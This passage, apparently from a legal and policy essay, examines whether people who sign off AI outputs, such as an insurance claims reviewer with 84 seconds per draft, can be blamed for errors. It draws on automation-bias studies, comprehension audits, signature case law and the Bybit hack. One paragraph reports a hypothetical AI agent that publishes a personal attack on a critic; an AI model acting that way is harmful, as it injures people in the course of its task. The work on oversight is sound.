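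The insurance reviewer can't see the model's reasons, but may need other evidence more. With the policy, the claim form and the surveyor's photographs, they might be able to judge a refusal without knowing anything about the model that drafted it. Similarly, the screens that helped Hossain's volunteers relied on a record of what the agent had done, not on the agent's explanation.

### What expertise adds

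*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

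| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy on such cases could not tell which of them could catch an error. Expertise mattered when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those ratings wrong. They had the images and the training to read them, so a lack of expertise is at most part of the explanation for their errors.

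Other research is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. So claims handlers may not do as badly as Anthropic's paid testers. But Dratsch's radiologists showed automation bias on a familiar task, so professional experience doesn't always prevent it.

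### Does accountability make reviewers more careful?

A rule that penalizes reviewers for bad approvals can prevent harm only if it leads them to catch more errors or to refuse drafts they can't assess. The threat of a penalty won't give reviewers information they lack, but it might lead those who can check a draft to do so. Psychologists have been testing that possibility since the 1990s.

In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes failed or gave wrong information. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But when the researchers looked back over the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may already have been more conscientious, in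 which case making others feel accountable would not have the same effect.

*Check the box!*, a study of automated recruitment, distinguishes accountability from responsibility in a way that fits the pilots quite well. Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify a decision, and usually comes from an employer or the law. Responsibility is closer to a duty to do the task, which people can take on for themselves. People tend to feel less responsible when they share a task, including with a machine.

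Holding people accountable helped in an experiment where 52 students had to identify enemies in simulated combat. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* compared an automated aid that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 60% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid unless the researchers had made them accountable.

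*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test. Liu and Wu randomly assigned licensed physicians to four groups and analysed results from 24 in each. Every physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasons for each, and could then change their mind if they disagreed with it. Physicians who had read a statement giving them full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in the control group. With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from about nine percentage points worse to ten better.

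Physicians who were told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers scored 49.6%, a fall that could be due to chance. They were also clearly worse at judging when they were right. The highest-scoring group, at 71.7%, saw a reminder of their responsibility at the moment they and the AI disagreed. Liu and Wu think the timing helped, but the other groups with a responsibility statement also saw different prompts during each case, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reminder's timing from the effect of its wording.

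The reminder could appear only because the physicians had written down their own diagnosis first. A claims reviewer who starts by reading the AI's draft may never form a separate view to compare with it. The physicians also faced no real lawsuit, patient or employer, so the experiment shows the effect of being told about responsibility, not of being liable.

Offering money has produced similarly weak results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for correct ratings did not significantly improve raters' accuracy or reduce their over-reliance on AI assistance, although an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay reduced over-reliance. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that performance pay had little effect on people who checked AI-generated labels. These checkers corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those who were sceptical of AI caught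 more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern of effort and attitudes in a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. Making it easier to reject a draft may therefore do more good than increasing the penalty for wrongly approving one, and it would be cheaper.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect individual penalties to work less well as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) sets it out in a simple model. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The final output is then correct with probability

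1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

A reviewer's effort *e* improves the result by *p* × *q*(*e*), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q*(*e*) is the chance that the effort catches an error. This benefit shrinks as the AI gets better. If the reviewer pays a penalty *L* for each error they approve, effort saves them *L* × *p* × *q*(*e*) on average. If the AI's error rate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the penalty has to be ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. Bastani and Cachon (2025) described a version of this problem, in which the cost of keeping people attentive can grow rapidly as AI becomes more accurate.

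In the insurance example, one draft in 300 was wrong. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 299 times a day, and a penalty big enough to change their behaviour might be more than they could pay. In the model, people weigh costs and benefits rationally, but some reviewers will read carefully because they think they should. Still, an employer with thousands of claims a day has a much stronger financial reason to prevent errors than any one of its reviewers.

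### Verifying without understanding

A person can sometimes establish that work is correct without understanding it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines, and the community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without sleep.

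Certification could be so quick because the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. If the statement is right and the checking program works, the hypothesis is proved, whether or not anyone finds the argument illuminating. A mathematician who signed off on the proof after running the program would not be rubber-stamping it, because the program would have rejected a proof with even one bad step.

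Few business, medical or legal outputs can be checked like this. Nobody has written, in a form a computer could test, everything that would make an insurance refusal correct. The policy might exclude damage from gradual deterioration, and whether a leak was gradual may depend on a photograph and a plumber's letter. A later test may confirm a diagnosis, but the doctor has to treat the patient before then. A computer can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists, but deciding whether the case supports the argument usually takes judgment.

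Partial checks can also give false confidence. The faulty programs in *Looks Fine to Me* passed their automatic tests, and some participants took that to mean the code was correct. Anthropic's automated check can examine every command without fatigue, but its approval is another model's judgment rather than a proof.

Deployers could still separate the parts of an output that a computer can verify from those that need a person. For an insurance claim, software could check the dates, the arithmetic and the quotations from the policy. The reviewer could then spend all 84 seconds on whether the leak was gradual, though that may not be enough time.

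### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Where no computer can verify the result, a deployer can at least check whether its people understand what they are approving. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to do this at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. It cites OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who has said that he barely looks at raw code any more.

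They also measured human review in public software projects run by AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. Where they detected no use of AI, people still formally reviewed about 80% of proposed changes, the same share as in early 2024, but by June 2026 reviewers were making fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines of code. For changes with detectable AI involvement, the comment rate was 36% of its early-2024 level. The share of changes that people sign off can therefore stay the same while the visible scrutiny behind each sign-off falls. This doesn't prove that reviewers are paying less attention, because better code might need fewer comments.

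A *comprehension audit* resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the team responsible at short notice so that they have little time to cram. The team must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. They must also say if an answer relies on something they learned after the work was finished, because the auditors are testing what they understood when they approved it.

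For each important aspect of the work, at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer questions about it. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem, and repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. Individuals should face no discipline, partly so that they have less reason to cheat.

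The auditors need only a sample to detect a widespread problem. If a proportion *f* of projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance of finding a failure requires 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if 5% would.

No AI company has tried these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading standards need work. They hope that the prospect of an audit will encourage people to keep up with what their AI systems produce, citing an earlier paper by Mosier on people who felt accountable for their decisions. Audits may not have this effect, because in the 1998 experiment the pilots who felt accountable did better, but those whom the researchers held accountable did not. Passing an audit also doesn't show that the work is correct, since a person can understand a design thoroughly and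 still share its author's mistake.

Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for research teams with the power to change their own work, but an insurer could adapt them for claims reviewers. Each week, it could choose a few approved refusals at random and ask the reviewer, without warning, what evidence supported each one. If the reviewer couldn't answer, the auditor could show them the full claim file and give them as much time as they wanted. A reviewer who then found the error had missed it earlier for lack of time, information or the will to look. The insurer's records would show how long they had spent on the claim and what had been on the screen. A reviewer who still couldn't find the error probably lacked the expertise to review that claim.

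## Whether the argument from careless signing carries over to AI approval

Suppose an audit shows that the insurance reviewer could not have spotted the wrongful refusal. Someone who thinks the reviewer should still pay for it could adapt an argument from the cases on careless signing:

1. Anyone who puts their name to something that others will rely on must take care to find out what it is.
2. A reviewer who approves an output they cannot assess has not taken that care.
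3. The person harmed by the output is in the position of an innocent third party.
4. The reviewer therefore bears the loss, unless they prove that they took care.

Nobody seems to have applied non est factum, or the duty to read, to people who approve AI outputs, so this argument is a reconstruction. The nearest writing is about contracts rather than employees who click "approve". *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that website terms bind people who don't understand them, if they understand that terms apply, and argues that the terms should equally bind a company whose bot visits the site. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) notes that agency law can settle whose act a contract was, but not what a clause means when nobody on that party's side read it.

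The argument has much in its favour. It protects outsiders, who can't see who looked at a file or for how long. It also stops people from benefiting from their own ignorance. If reviewers could escape blame by showing that they hadn't understood a draft, they would be safest never opening the file. And it puts the burden of proof on the reviewer, who knows whether they read the plumber's report, rather than on the claimant, who has only a letter.

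These advantages are smaller when the reviewer works for someone else. A claims handler may not have the money to compensate anyone. The rule would also give the insurer a reason to keep its reviewers ignorant, because employees who can't assess the drafts can never prove they were careful and so would always be held liable.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the other three steps either, unless the loss must fall on the reviewer or the person harmed. That was nearly true in Mrs Gallie's case, because Lee had spent the money. In the insurance example, though, the insurer is still in business and can pay.

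### What the reviewer puts their name to

Most people would accept the duty in step 1, that someone who vouches for a decision ought to have some idea what it is. But a careless signer only loses a defence, and the document then takes effect as written. Mrs Gallie's deed therefore transferred her house. A refusal letter states that the insurer will not pay. It contains no promise by the reviewer, so the reviewer would owe the claimant nothing under it. To get money from the reviewer, the claimant would have to prove the tort of negligence.

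The reviewer also acts on someone else's behalf. The England and Wales Court of Appeal recorded that when Michael Steed's mother signed away his London house, the building society sued only him, although she was still alive when the case began. The drover who signed the railway's terms bound the cattle owner. If AI approval follows these cases, a careless approval binds the insurer.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists three questions the general law has to settle after a person approves an AI agent's action: whether the approver had authority, whether the act binds the organisation, and whether the other side may rely on it. It proposes answering them in advance by having people give such approvals under legal instruments already in force. These questions concern the organisation and the people it deals with, not what the approver personally owes.

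The argument works better for people who approve things for themselves. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* describes an AI agent that fills a shopping basket but buys nothing until the user says yes, and treats this as ordinary online contracting. A user who says yes without looking is in much the same position as Harriet L'Estrange. The user knows they are making a purchase, could have read the details, and is spending their own money.

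### Whether it is careless to approve what one cannot understand

Step 2 treats inability as carelessness, but people who cannot read have the best claim to non est factum, provided they take whatever precautions they can.

A defender of step 2 could point out that Petelin thought he knew what he was signing, whereas the reviewer knows they can't tell a good refusal from a bad one and approves it anyway. This makes the reviewer more like the client who signs whatever their solicitor gives them, or a guarantor who signs a document in a language they can't read. One Hong Kong judge thought such a guarantor necessarily negligent unless somebody had misled them.

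But the reasons for holding such people to their signatures don't carry over easily to AI approval. In a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in Steed's case, Lord Wilberforce said that binding competent adults who sign without inquiry reflects "a rule of common sense on the exigency of busy lives". Busy people sign things unread because reading everything would be a greater burden than an occasional unwelcome surprise. They keep the time they save, so it seems fair that they also bear the risk. In the insurance example, the insurer gets the benefit, because it pays one salary for 300 decisions a day. The reviewer still works a full day and would bear the risk without getting anything in return.

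Judges have also tied care to what the signer could have done. Connell quotes Judge Anthony Thornton's summary in *Yardley*, where the test is whether the signer took "all reasonable precautions available to him before signing". He also quotes the High Court of Australia's description in *Petelin* of people who "through no fault of their own are unable to have any understanding" of a particular document. Unlike Lord Reid's similar phrase, the Australian wording does not list causes personal to the signer, so it could cover a document that nobody in the signer's position could have understood.

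Reading more carefully won't help a reviewer if the screen leaves out the evidence. The reviewer could avoid approving a bad draft by refusing every draft, but whether that is a real option depends on the job. A hospital consultant who doubts an AI system's reading of a scan can usually order another scan or ask a colleague. If she approves a reading she can't assess, she has been careless, and step 2 is true of her. A claims handler who refused all 300 drafts would soon lose their job, and the claimant would probably get the same letter from their replacement.

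An easier precaution is to tell the employer. An email saying "I can't tell whether these refusals are right" takes a few minutes, and it is the closest thing in this job to asking what a document is. A reviewer who never sends it may be slightly careless. But an insurer that set the pace already knows that the reviewer can't tell, so the silence probably changes nothing. The silence matters more if the insurer doesn't know. Suppose the reviewer got the job by inventing a qualification in building surveying, and the insurer assigned them difficult claims because of it. That reviewer could have prevented the loss by telling the insurer the truth.

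Step 2 is therefore true of reviewers who could have refused, and of those who hid that they could not understand the output. It is doubtful for a junior employee who does the job exactly as the employer designed it.

### What the claimant relied on

As Lord Reid said in a passage reproduced in *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*, an innocent third party who has relied on the signed document will suffer a loss if the signer can have it declared a nullity.

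The claimant with the wrongful refusal fits neither half of this description. She may not know that anyone signed off the letter, and she would welcome a ruling that it was a nullity, because the letter harms her. The Anglia, by contrast, needed Mrs Gallie's deed to be valid. The claimant is suing over an injury, and the only document she wants to enforce is her policy, which the reviewer never signed.

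The claimant would be much more like the Anglia if the AI system had wrongly accepted her £20,000 claim for a roof, the reviewer had approved the letter, and she had hired a builder on the strength of it. She would want to hold somebody to the letter. If the insurer replied that its reviewer hadn't understood what they were approving, it would be making Michael Steed's argument, which failed. So the analogy works fairly well for approvals that people act on, such as acceptances, quotations and payments, but the claim it supports is against the insurer in whose name the letter went out.

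Even if innocence matters rather than reliance, the claimant's innocence can't show that the loss belongs to the person who signed. She may be more innocent than the Anglia was, since a lender chooses its borrowers and can ask them questions, while she simply had a leak. That is a strong reason for somebody to compensate her. But it is the ordinary reason for compensating people whom others have carelessly injured, and it would be just as strong if no human being had signed anything.

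Some claimants do rely on the human check. If the letter says that a trained member of staff has reviewed the decision, a claimant may decide that an appeal would be hopeless. She has then relied on the sign-off to her detriment, which is close to what Côté thought the law should require before holding a careless signer liable. But the insurer made the statement she relied on, and the reviewer may not know that the letter contains it.

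### Proof, and dividing the loss

Step 4 puts the onus on the reviewer because the reviewer knows what was done. Someone still has to prove it, perhaps years later, and the records are inadequate for that. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examines the terms and documentation of Cursor, an AI coding tool. The terms make the user responsible for evaluating what the tool produces. Yet the record of an approval looks the same whether a person or an automated classifier made the judgement, so it doesn't show whether the user evaluated anything. The study covered 32 pages of documentation and found no general requirement that a person approve the tool's changes before they go into the main body of code.

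A reviewer who had checked a draft thoroughly might be unable to prove it from such a record, and whoever carries the onus would then lose. The deployer is better placed to supply the missing evidence, because it can choose a system that logs how long each file was open and what appeared on the screen, and it keeps the logs when the reviewer changes jobs. If the onus should follow access to evidence, much of it should fall on the deployer.

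Non est factum also provides no way to divide a loss within an organisation. Employment law determines how much an employee should repay an employer, and the answer varies by country. This variation affected the software described in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which finds AI agents on company computers and shows the user a notice about the rules. An early version of the notice told employees that they remained responsible for anything an agent did on their computer. The developers removed that sentence because it might misstate the law in some countries. In France, for instance, an employee's liability to the employer is limited, and the employer is liable to outsiders for what its employees do.

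People would also like to give the machine a share of the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses the term "blame leakage" in discussing where that share goes. An AI system can't pay, so if jurors think it was partly at fault, either the deployer or the user has to pay more, or the victim receives less. As an illustration, the study supposes that the machine's whole share should go to the deployer. Companies generally can't avoid liability by saying that an employee made an independent decision, so it would be odd if they could do so by saying the same about an AI system. Under the argument from careless signing, the whole share would instead go to the reviewer, who usually has the least control over the machine.

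### The deployer as the party seeking to enforce the sign-off

The argument concerns a dispute between the reviewer and the claimant. But the insurer has the most to gain from saying "you approved it", which it may do when deciding whom to dismiss or when looking for someone to share the cost of the claim. In those disputes, the insurer is the party trying to enforce the sign-off against the reviewer.

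In Australia, carelessness may count against a signer only when the party enforcing the document is innocent. Cullen, who wanted Petelin's land, was not innocent. Wiki Law School's *Contracts/Non est factum* quotes the judges as saying that he was not a person "without knowledge or reason to doubt the validity of the appellant's signature".

The insurer would fail that test too. It chose the reviewer, decided what the screen would show and set the quota, and it could work out that 300 sign-offs in a seven-hour day left 84 seconds for each. It therefore had every reason to doubt that the sign-off meant much. The Anglia, by contrast, saw Mrs Gallie's deed only after she had signed it and had no way of knowing that her spectacles were broken.

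Connell expects more of contracting parties than of strangers. The insurer also resembles a contracting party, because it dealt with the reviewer before the approval and was responsible for what the reviewer saw. Connell cites *Scriven Bros v Hindley & Co* (1913), in which there was no contract because one side's confusing paperwork had caused the other side's mistake. A screen that hides the reason for a refusal is similarly confusing.

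Petelin thought he was signing a receipt, whereas the reviewer knows the letter is a refusal. The reviewer's mistake is therefore too small for the plea, no matter who is seeking enforcement. Only the reasoning about innocence carries over. Someone who arranges for another person to sign without understanding can't later treat the signature as evidence that the signer understood.

An insurer might reply that it never asked the reviewer to understand the decisions, only to catch letters with the wrong name or a missing page, and 84 seconds is enough for that. This answers the charge that it set an impossible task, but it also means that the sign-off covers only names and pages. The insurer couldn't then blame the reviewer for missing a bad decision about a leak, or tell claimants that a person had reviewed the decision.

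*Acting with AI*, a 2026 proposal for applying tort law to AI agents, gives similar weight to the organisation's choices. It considers an agent that responds to criticism by writing and publishing a personal attack on the critic. The person who set the agent going may be liable, depending on how much freedom they knowingly gave it and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer may still bear the main liability if its system could publish false claims "without meaningful review". Nobody looked at the attack before it was published, so the case does not involve a nominal check, but a check that cannot detect the fault protects the critic no better than having none.

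Some deployers are much closer to the Anglia than to Cullen. Suppose an insurer hires qualified surveyors, gives them an hour for each disputed leak and shows them the whole file, but one surveyor approves drafts without reading them. The insurer has no reason to doubt the sign-offs until complaints arrive, so it can fairly hold the surveyor's carelessness against them.

### When the developer misled the deployer

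An insurer that sets its reviewers an impossible quota may say that it was deceived too. The developer may have exaggerated the system's accuracy, or promised that the screen would show everything a reviewer needed to decide in a minute.

This doesn't help the insurer against the claimant, at least by the logic of the signature cases. Lee lied to Mrs Gallie, and she still lost to an outsider who knew nothing of the lie. An insurer that sends out refusals because it trusts a developer's assurances is relying on the developer much as she relied on Lee, and it could afford better advice than she could.

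This reply is more serious against the reviewer, because an employer that reasonably thought the task was possible had less reason to doubt the sign-offs. Connell thinks that when someone unconnected with the enforcer tricks a signer of full capacity, an innocent enforcer should still be able to enforce the contract. On that view, the reviewer, not the insurer, would bear the consequences of the developer's falsehood.

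But the insurer is connected with the developer. It selected the developer, paid it and could ask it difficult questions, while the reviewer could do none of these things. The developer also cannot mislead the insurer about some facts, because the insurer knows its own quota and whom it hired. The insurer could find out the rest by testing its reviewers with planted errors. It would have a good claim to innocence if it ran an honest test of this kind and got reassuring results, even if they later proved misleading, but not if it relied on a sales presentation.

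If the developer did mislead the insurer, the insurer's natural remedy is to recover the money from the developer. Their contract may make that difficult, but the reviewer had no say in its terms, and the difficulty is a reason for the insurer to negotiate better ones.

### Three versions of the refused claim

Suppose the policy covers burst pipes and excludes slow leaks. The claimant's pipe burst, and the AI system drafts a refusal that calls it a slow leak.

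In one version, the reviewer has ten minutes, a plumber's report saying that the pipe burst overnight, and the training to understand it, but approves the refusal without opening the report. The argument is strongest here. The reviewer could have found the error and didn't look, and the insurer had no reason to doubt the approval, so the reviewer is the one at fault. But the argument can't justify the amount the reviewer would owe. Failing to open one report may be a small lapse in a long career, and the claimant's loss may be her house. The law of non est factum didn't address proportion because the signer lost only what they had signed away.

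If the reviewer instead has no report and only 84 seconds, they can't tell a burst pipe from a slow leak, and they approve the draft knowing this. If refusing was not a real option, it is hard to say what precaution the reviewer neglected, and the insurer cannot fairly complain of carelessness under conditions it created. The result is different for a reviewer who hid something from the insurer or knowingly confirmed a false statement such as "I have assessed this claim", and for a senior professional who could have sent the draft back without risk, because these people had a choice. In every case, the claimant can still seek payment from the insurer, since none of this affects what the policy covers.

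In another version, the reviewer asks about the words "slow leak", and a team leader falsely says that the plumber confirmed it. This reviewer is much like Petelin, who relied on an explanation from the other side because he had no practical alternative. The team leader speaks for the insurer as Clements spoke for Cullen. Connell also mentions *Curtis v The Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co Ltd* (1951), in which the enforcer had misrepresented the contract's contents, and he reads it as a case where the enforcer's responsibility for the mistake defeats the contract. The insurer can't fairly hold the reviewer to an approval that its own team leader obtained with a false answer.

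The reviewer might instead ask the AI system and receive a fluent but mistaken explanation. *Law at the Speed of AI* states that an AI agent is not an agent in law, so the insurer is not responsible for the system's words in quite the way that Cullen was responsible for Clements's. But the insurer did provide the system as the reviewer's source of information, which should have nearly the same effect. A better objection is that asking a system whether its own draft is correct is a weak precaution, rather like Mrs Gallie asking Lee when she could have asked someone else. Asking only the system was careless if the reviewer had a helpful surveyor at the next desk, but if the insurer provided no other source, the reviewer took the one precaution available.

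### When the screen shows the wrong transaction

In the remaining version, the reviewer reads on the screen that the insurer will pay the claim and approves, but the system sends a refusal. This is the only version in which the reviewer makes the kind of mistake that non est factum requires, since paying a claim and refusing it differ at least as much as a receipt and an option on land.

Something similar happened on 21 February 2025 at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, although the people involved were approving an ordinary transfer, not an AI system's output. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how Ben Zhou, the chief executive, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer of ether, a digital currency, between two company accounts. Bybit required several approvals so that no one person could move the money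 alone. Half an hour after Zhou approved the transfer from his home in Singapore, the chief financial officer called to tell him that all the ether was gone.

According to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*, the screen showed Bybit's signers the transfer they expected, but they approved a completely different transaction. It gave control of the account to hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea. The hackers took about $1.5 billion, which *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history* (McGrath, 2025) reported as the largest theft the industry had seen. They had tampered with Safe, a free outside product that Bybit used for approvals. Having three signers helped little because all of them relied on the same false information.

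Bybit bore the loss. It did not have enough ether to cover the theft, so Zhou borrowed from other firms and drew on corporate reserves. One rival exchange lent 40,000 ether, worth about $100 million, without asking for interest or security. Zhou told the New York Times that Bybit met all withdrawal requests within 12 hours, and according to a statement carried by AAP, it restored its clients' missing ether within 72 hours. None of these accounts mentions any payment by the three signers. Bybit (2026) announced in August that it was suing North Korea. By then it had recovered $48.4 million, and exchanges and custodians had frozen about $30.5 million more, together roughly 5% of what the hackers took.

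Bybit was a deployer misled by its supplier's product. In *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025), the company blamed the outside approval service and stressed that the attack had not breached its own infrastructure. That appears to be right, but it doesn't make Bybit wholly innocent, because its staff had noticed three or four months earlier that Safe did not work properly with another of the company's security systems. "We should have upgraded and moved away from Safe," Zhou said in an interview quoted by Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* also notes that Bybit kept using the software despite knowing of the problem.

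Recovering the money from the supplier would not be easy. ChainCatcher quotes terms under which the company behind Safe is liable to non-paying users only for intentional harm, gross negligence or fraudulently concealing a defect. An insurer that buys its AI system on similar terms could bear most of the loss if the screen misdescribed what the system was doing.

It is less clear whether the signers were careless. Each also had to approve the transaction on a separate hardware device, which holds the signer's digital key and can display transaction details. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports an analyst's view that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device. Zhou, who signed last, admitted he had not checked fully. If the device would have revealed the switch, he is like the reviewer who had the plumber's report and didn't open it.

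The display may not have revealed much. Security specialists had complained for years about *blind signing*, in which people approve transactions that their devices don't show in a form they can interpret. Blockworks reports that Fireblocks blamed the theft partly on the device requiring this. Fireblocks sells a rival product, so it had a reason to fault the device, but if it was right, studying the display for longer would not have helped the signer. He would then be closer to the reviewer who had 84 seconds and no file. Testing this would require showing the display to other experienced signers and seeing whether they noticed anything wrong.

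Designers of AI approval screens face the same problem when they give reviewers a clear summary. Hossain and colleagues, whose reorganised screen seemed to reduce harmful approvals, warn that people may come to trust such a summary even when it is wrong. They want every statement in the summary to link to evidence the reviewer can inspect, and the summary to show where evidence is missing. They have not yet tested how many people would catch a false summary.

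A reviewer who has such a link and ignores it takes on some of the risk. But most claims reviewers have only the one screen. If it shows that the insurer is paying, reviewers who read it and agree have taken every precaution their employer made available to them.

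## Who is liable today when the human check was nominal

When the human check was nominal, a claimant who recovers money will usually get it from an organisation rather than from the reviewer who approved the output. The reviewer's fault can still matter, because in some cases the organisation is liable only if its employee did something wrong. Few judgments concern AI, so much of this section relies on older cases and lawyers' predictions.

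### The reviewer in England

A claimant seeking damages from a reviewer has to prove negligence in the ordinary way, starting with a duty of care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason to change this for AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the Taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty whether or not AI helps read the scan.

The insurance reviewer probably owes the claimant no such duty. English judges rarely require someone to protect another person from purely financial loss unless they have taken on some responsibility towards that person. A claims handler who releases a letter in the insurer's name has had no dealings with the person who receives it.

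Employees who certify work negligently can be personally liable for it. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), a surveyor signed a negligent valuation of a house for the firm that employed him. The firm's owner went bankrupt and there was no insurance to cover the claim, so the buyer sued the surveyor. The Court of Appeal held him personally liable by two votes to one. A qualified reviewer whose certificate outsiders rely on could likewise have to pay if the deployer became insolvent.

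The standard of care varies with the profession, the task and the situation, and judges will need expert evidence about it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that a professional who doesn't understand an AI tool well enough will struggle to show that they used it with reasonable care. Failing to oversee its outputs is also likely to be negligent. But if a clinician reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, the claim against the clinician fails.

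A person can understand a tool without being able to check each of its outputs. A radiologist may know how often a system misses small tumours, and in which patients, even if she can't see those tumours herself. She could still use it carefully, for instance by ordering another scan for the patients most at risk. The insurance reviewer doesn't know how often the drafts are wrong or which ones to doubt.

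The English Court of Appeal considered a failed check in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986). A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so its monitor gave misleadingly low oxygen readings and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. The junior had asked a more senior doctor to check the catheter's position on an X-ray, and the senior doctor missed the mistake. The court held that the junior had done enough by asking, and that the senior doctor had been negligent. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness. The senior doctor could read an X-ray and had one in front of him, so the case supports holding a capable reviewer to a real check. One of the judges also thought that a health authority could be directly at fault for providing doctors without enough skill or experience for the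 job, a view closer to the insurer's position.

A careless reviewer is not liable if taking care would not have prevented the loss. Clyde & Co point out that a patient must prove what would probably have happened if the clinician had acted properly. A reviewer who approves a refusal without reading it has probably not caused the loss if nothing in the file could have exposed the error. The Taskforce expects experts to help answer such questions through experiments, such as rerunning a system with different inputs. Planting errors in the drafts a reviewer checks could provide similar evidence of whether the reviewer catches them.

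Missing records will tend to help the claimant. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes a principle under which judges assess a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. The Taskforce suggests applying it to a professional who should have recorded why they thought an output was reliable but did not. This eases the claimant's task but, unlike non est factum, does not reverse the onus.

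### The deployer in England

To hold the employer vicariously liable for a nominal check, the claimant must show that the reviewer was careless, and the worse the reviewer's working conditions were, the harder that is. If nobody could have done better in 84 seconds, the reviewer may not have been careless, in which case the employer is not vicariously liable. The claimant would then argue that the employer was itself negligent in setting up the check that way, and the same working conditions would be her best evidence.

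Organisations with a non-delegable duty find it harder to avoid liability. A&O Shearman report that, on the Taskforce's analysis, an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step to keep patients safe. Whether a doctor glanced at the output or studied it would then make no difference to the patient's claim against the trust. Shoosmiths note that such duties are rare. As the UK Supreme Court defined them in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), they make an organisation liable for the negligence of whoever it gave the task to, so it is less certain that a trust would be liable if the developer had also been careful and the tool still failed.

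An insurer doesn't owe its customers a duty of that kind, but it has a contract with them. Since 2017, every insurance contract governed by English law has included a term that the insurer will pay valid claims within a reasonable time, and a customer can recover damages for breach of it on top of the claim itself. The insurer has a defence if it shows that it had reasonable grounds for disputing the claim, though the way it handled the claim can still count against it. The quality of the human check directly affects that defence. If nobody opened the plumber's report saying that the pipe burst, the insurer will struggle to show reasonable grounds, and the reviewer's sign-off does not supply any.

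An NHS trust that has paid a patient can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the developer is also liable to the patient for the same damage. The judge can then order the developer to pay whatever share is just given its responsibility, up to the full amount. The developer would probably argue that its instructions called for a competent human check and that the trust provided a token one. The trust would reply that no radiologist could have spotted the error.

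### The developer in England

That reply is also relevant to whether the developer owed the patient a duty at all. According to the Taskforce, a company that builds a narrow medical application may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that the application's outputs were likely to contain errors that radiologists would have difficulty detecting and that would cause harm. The case against the developer is therefore stronger when a human check can achieve less. A company that makes a general-purpose model is less likely to owe a duty, because it may be unable to foresee how others will use the model.

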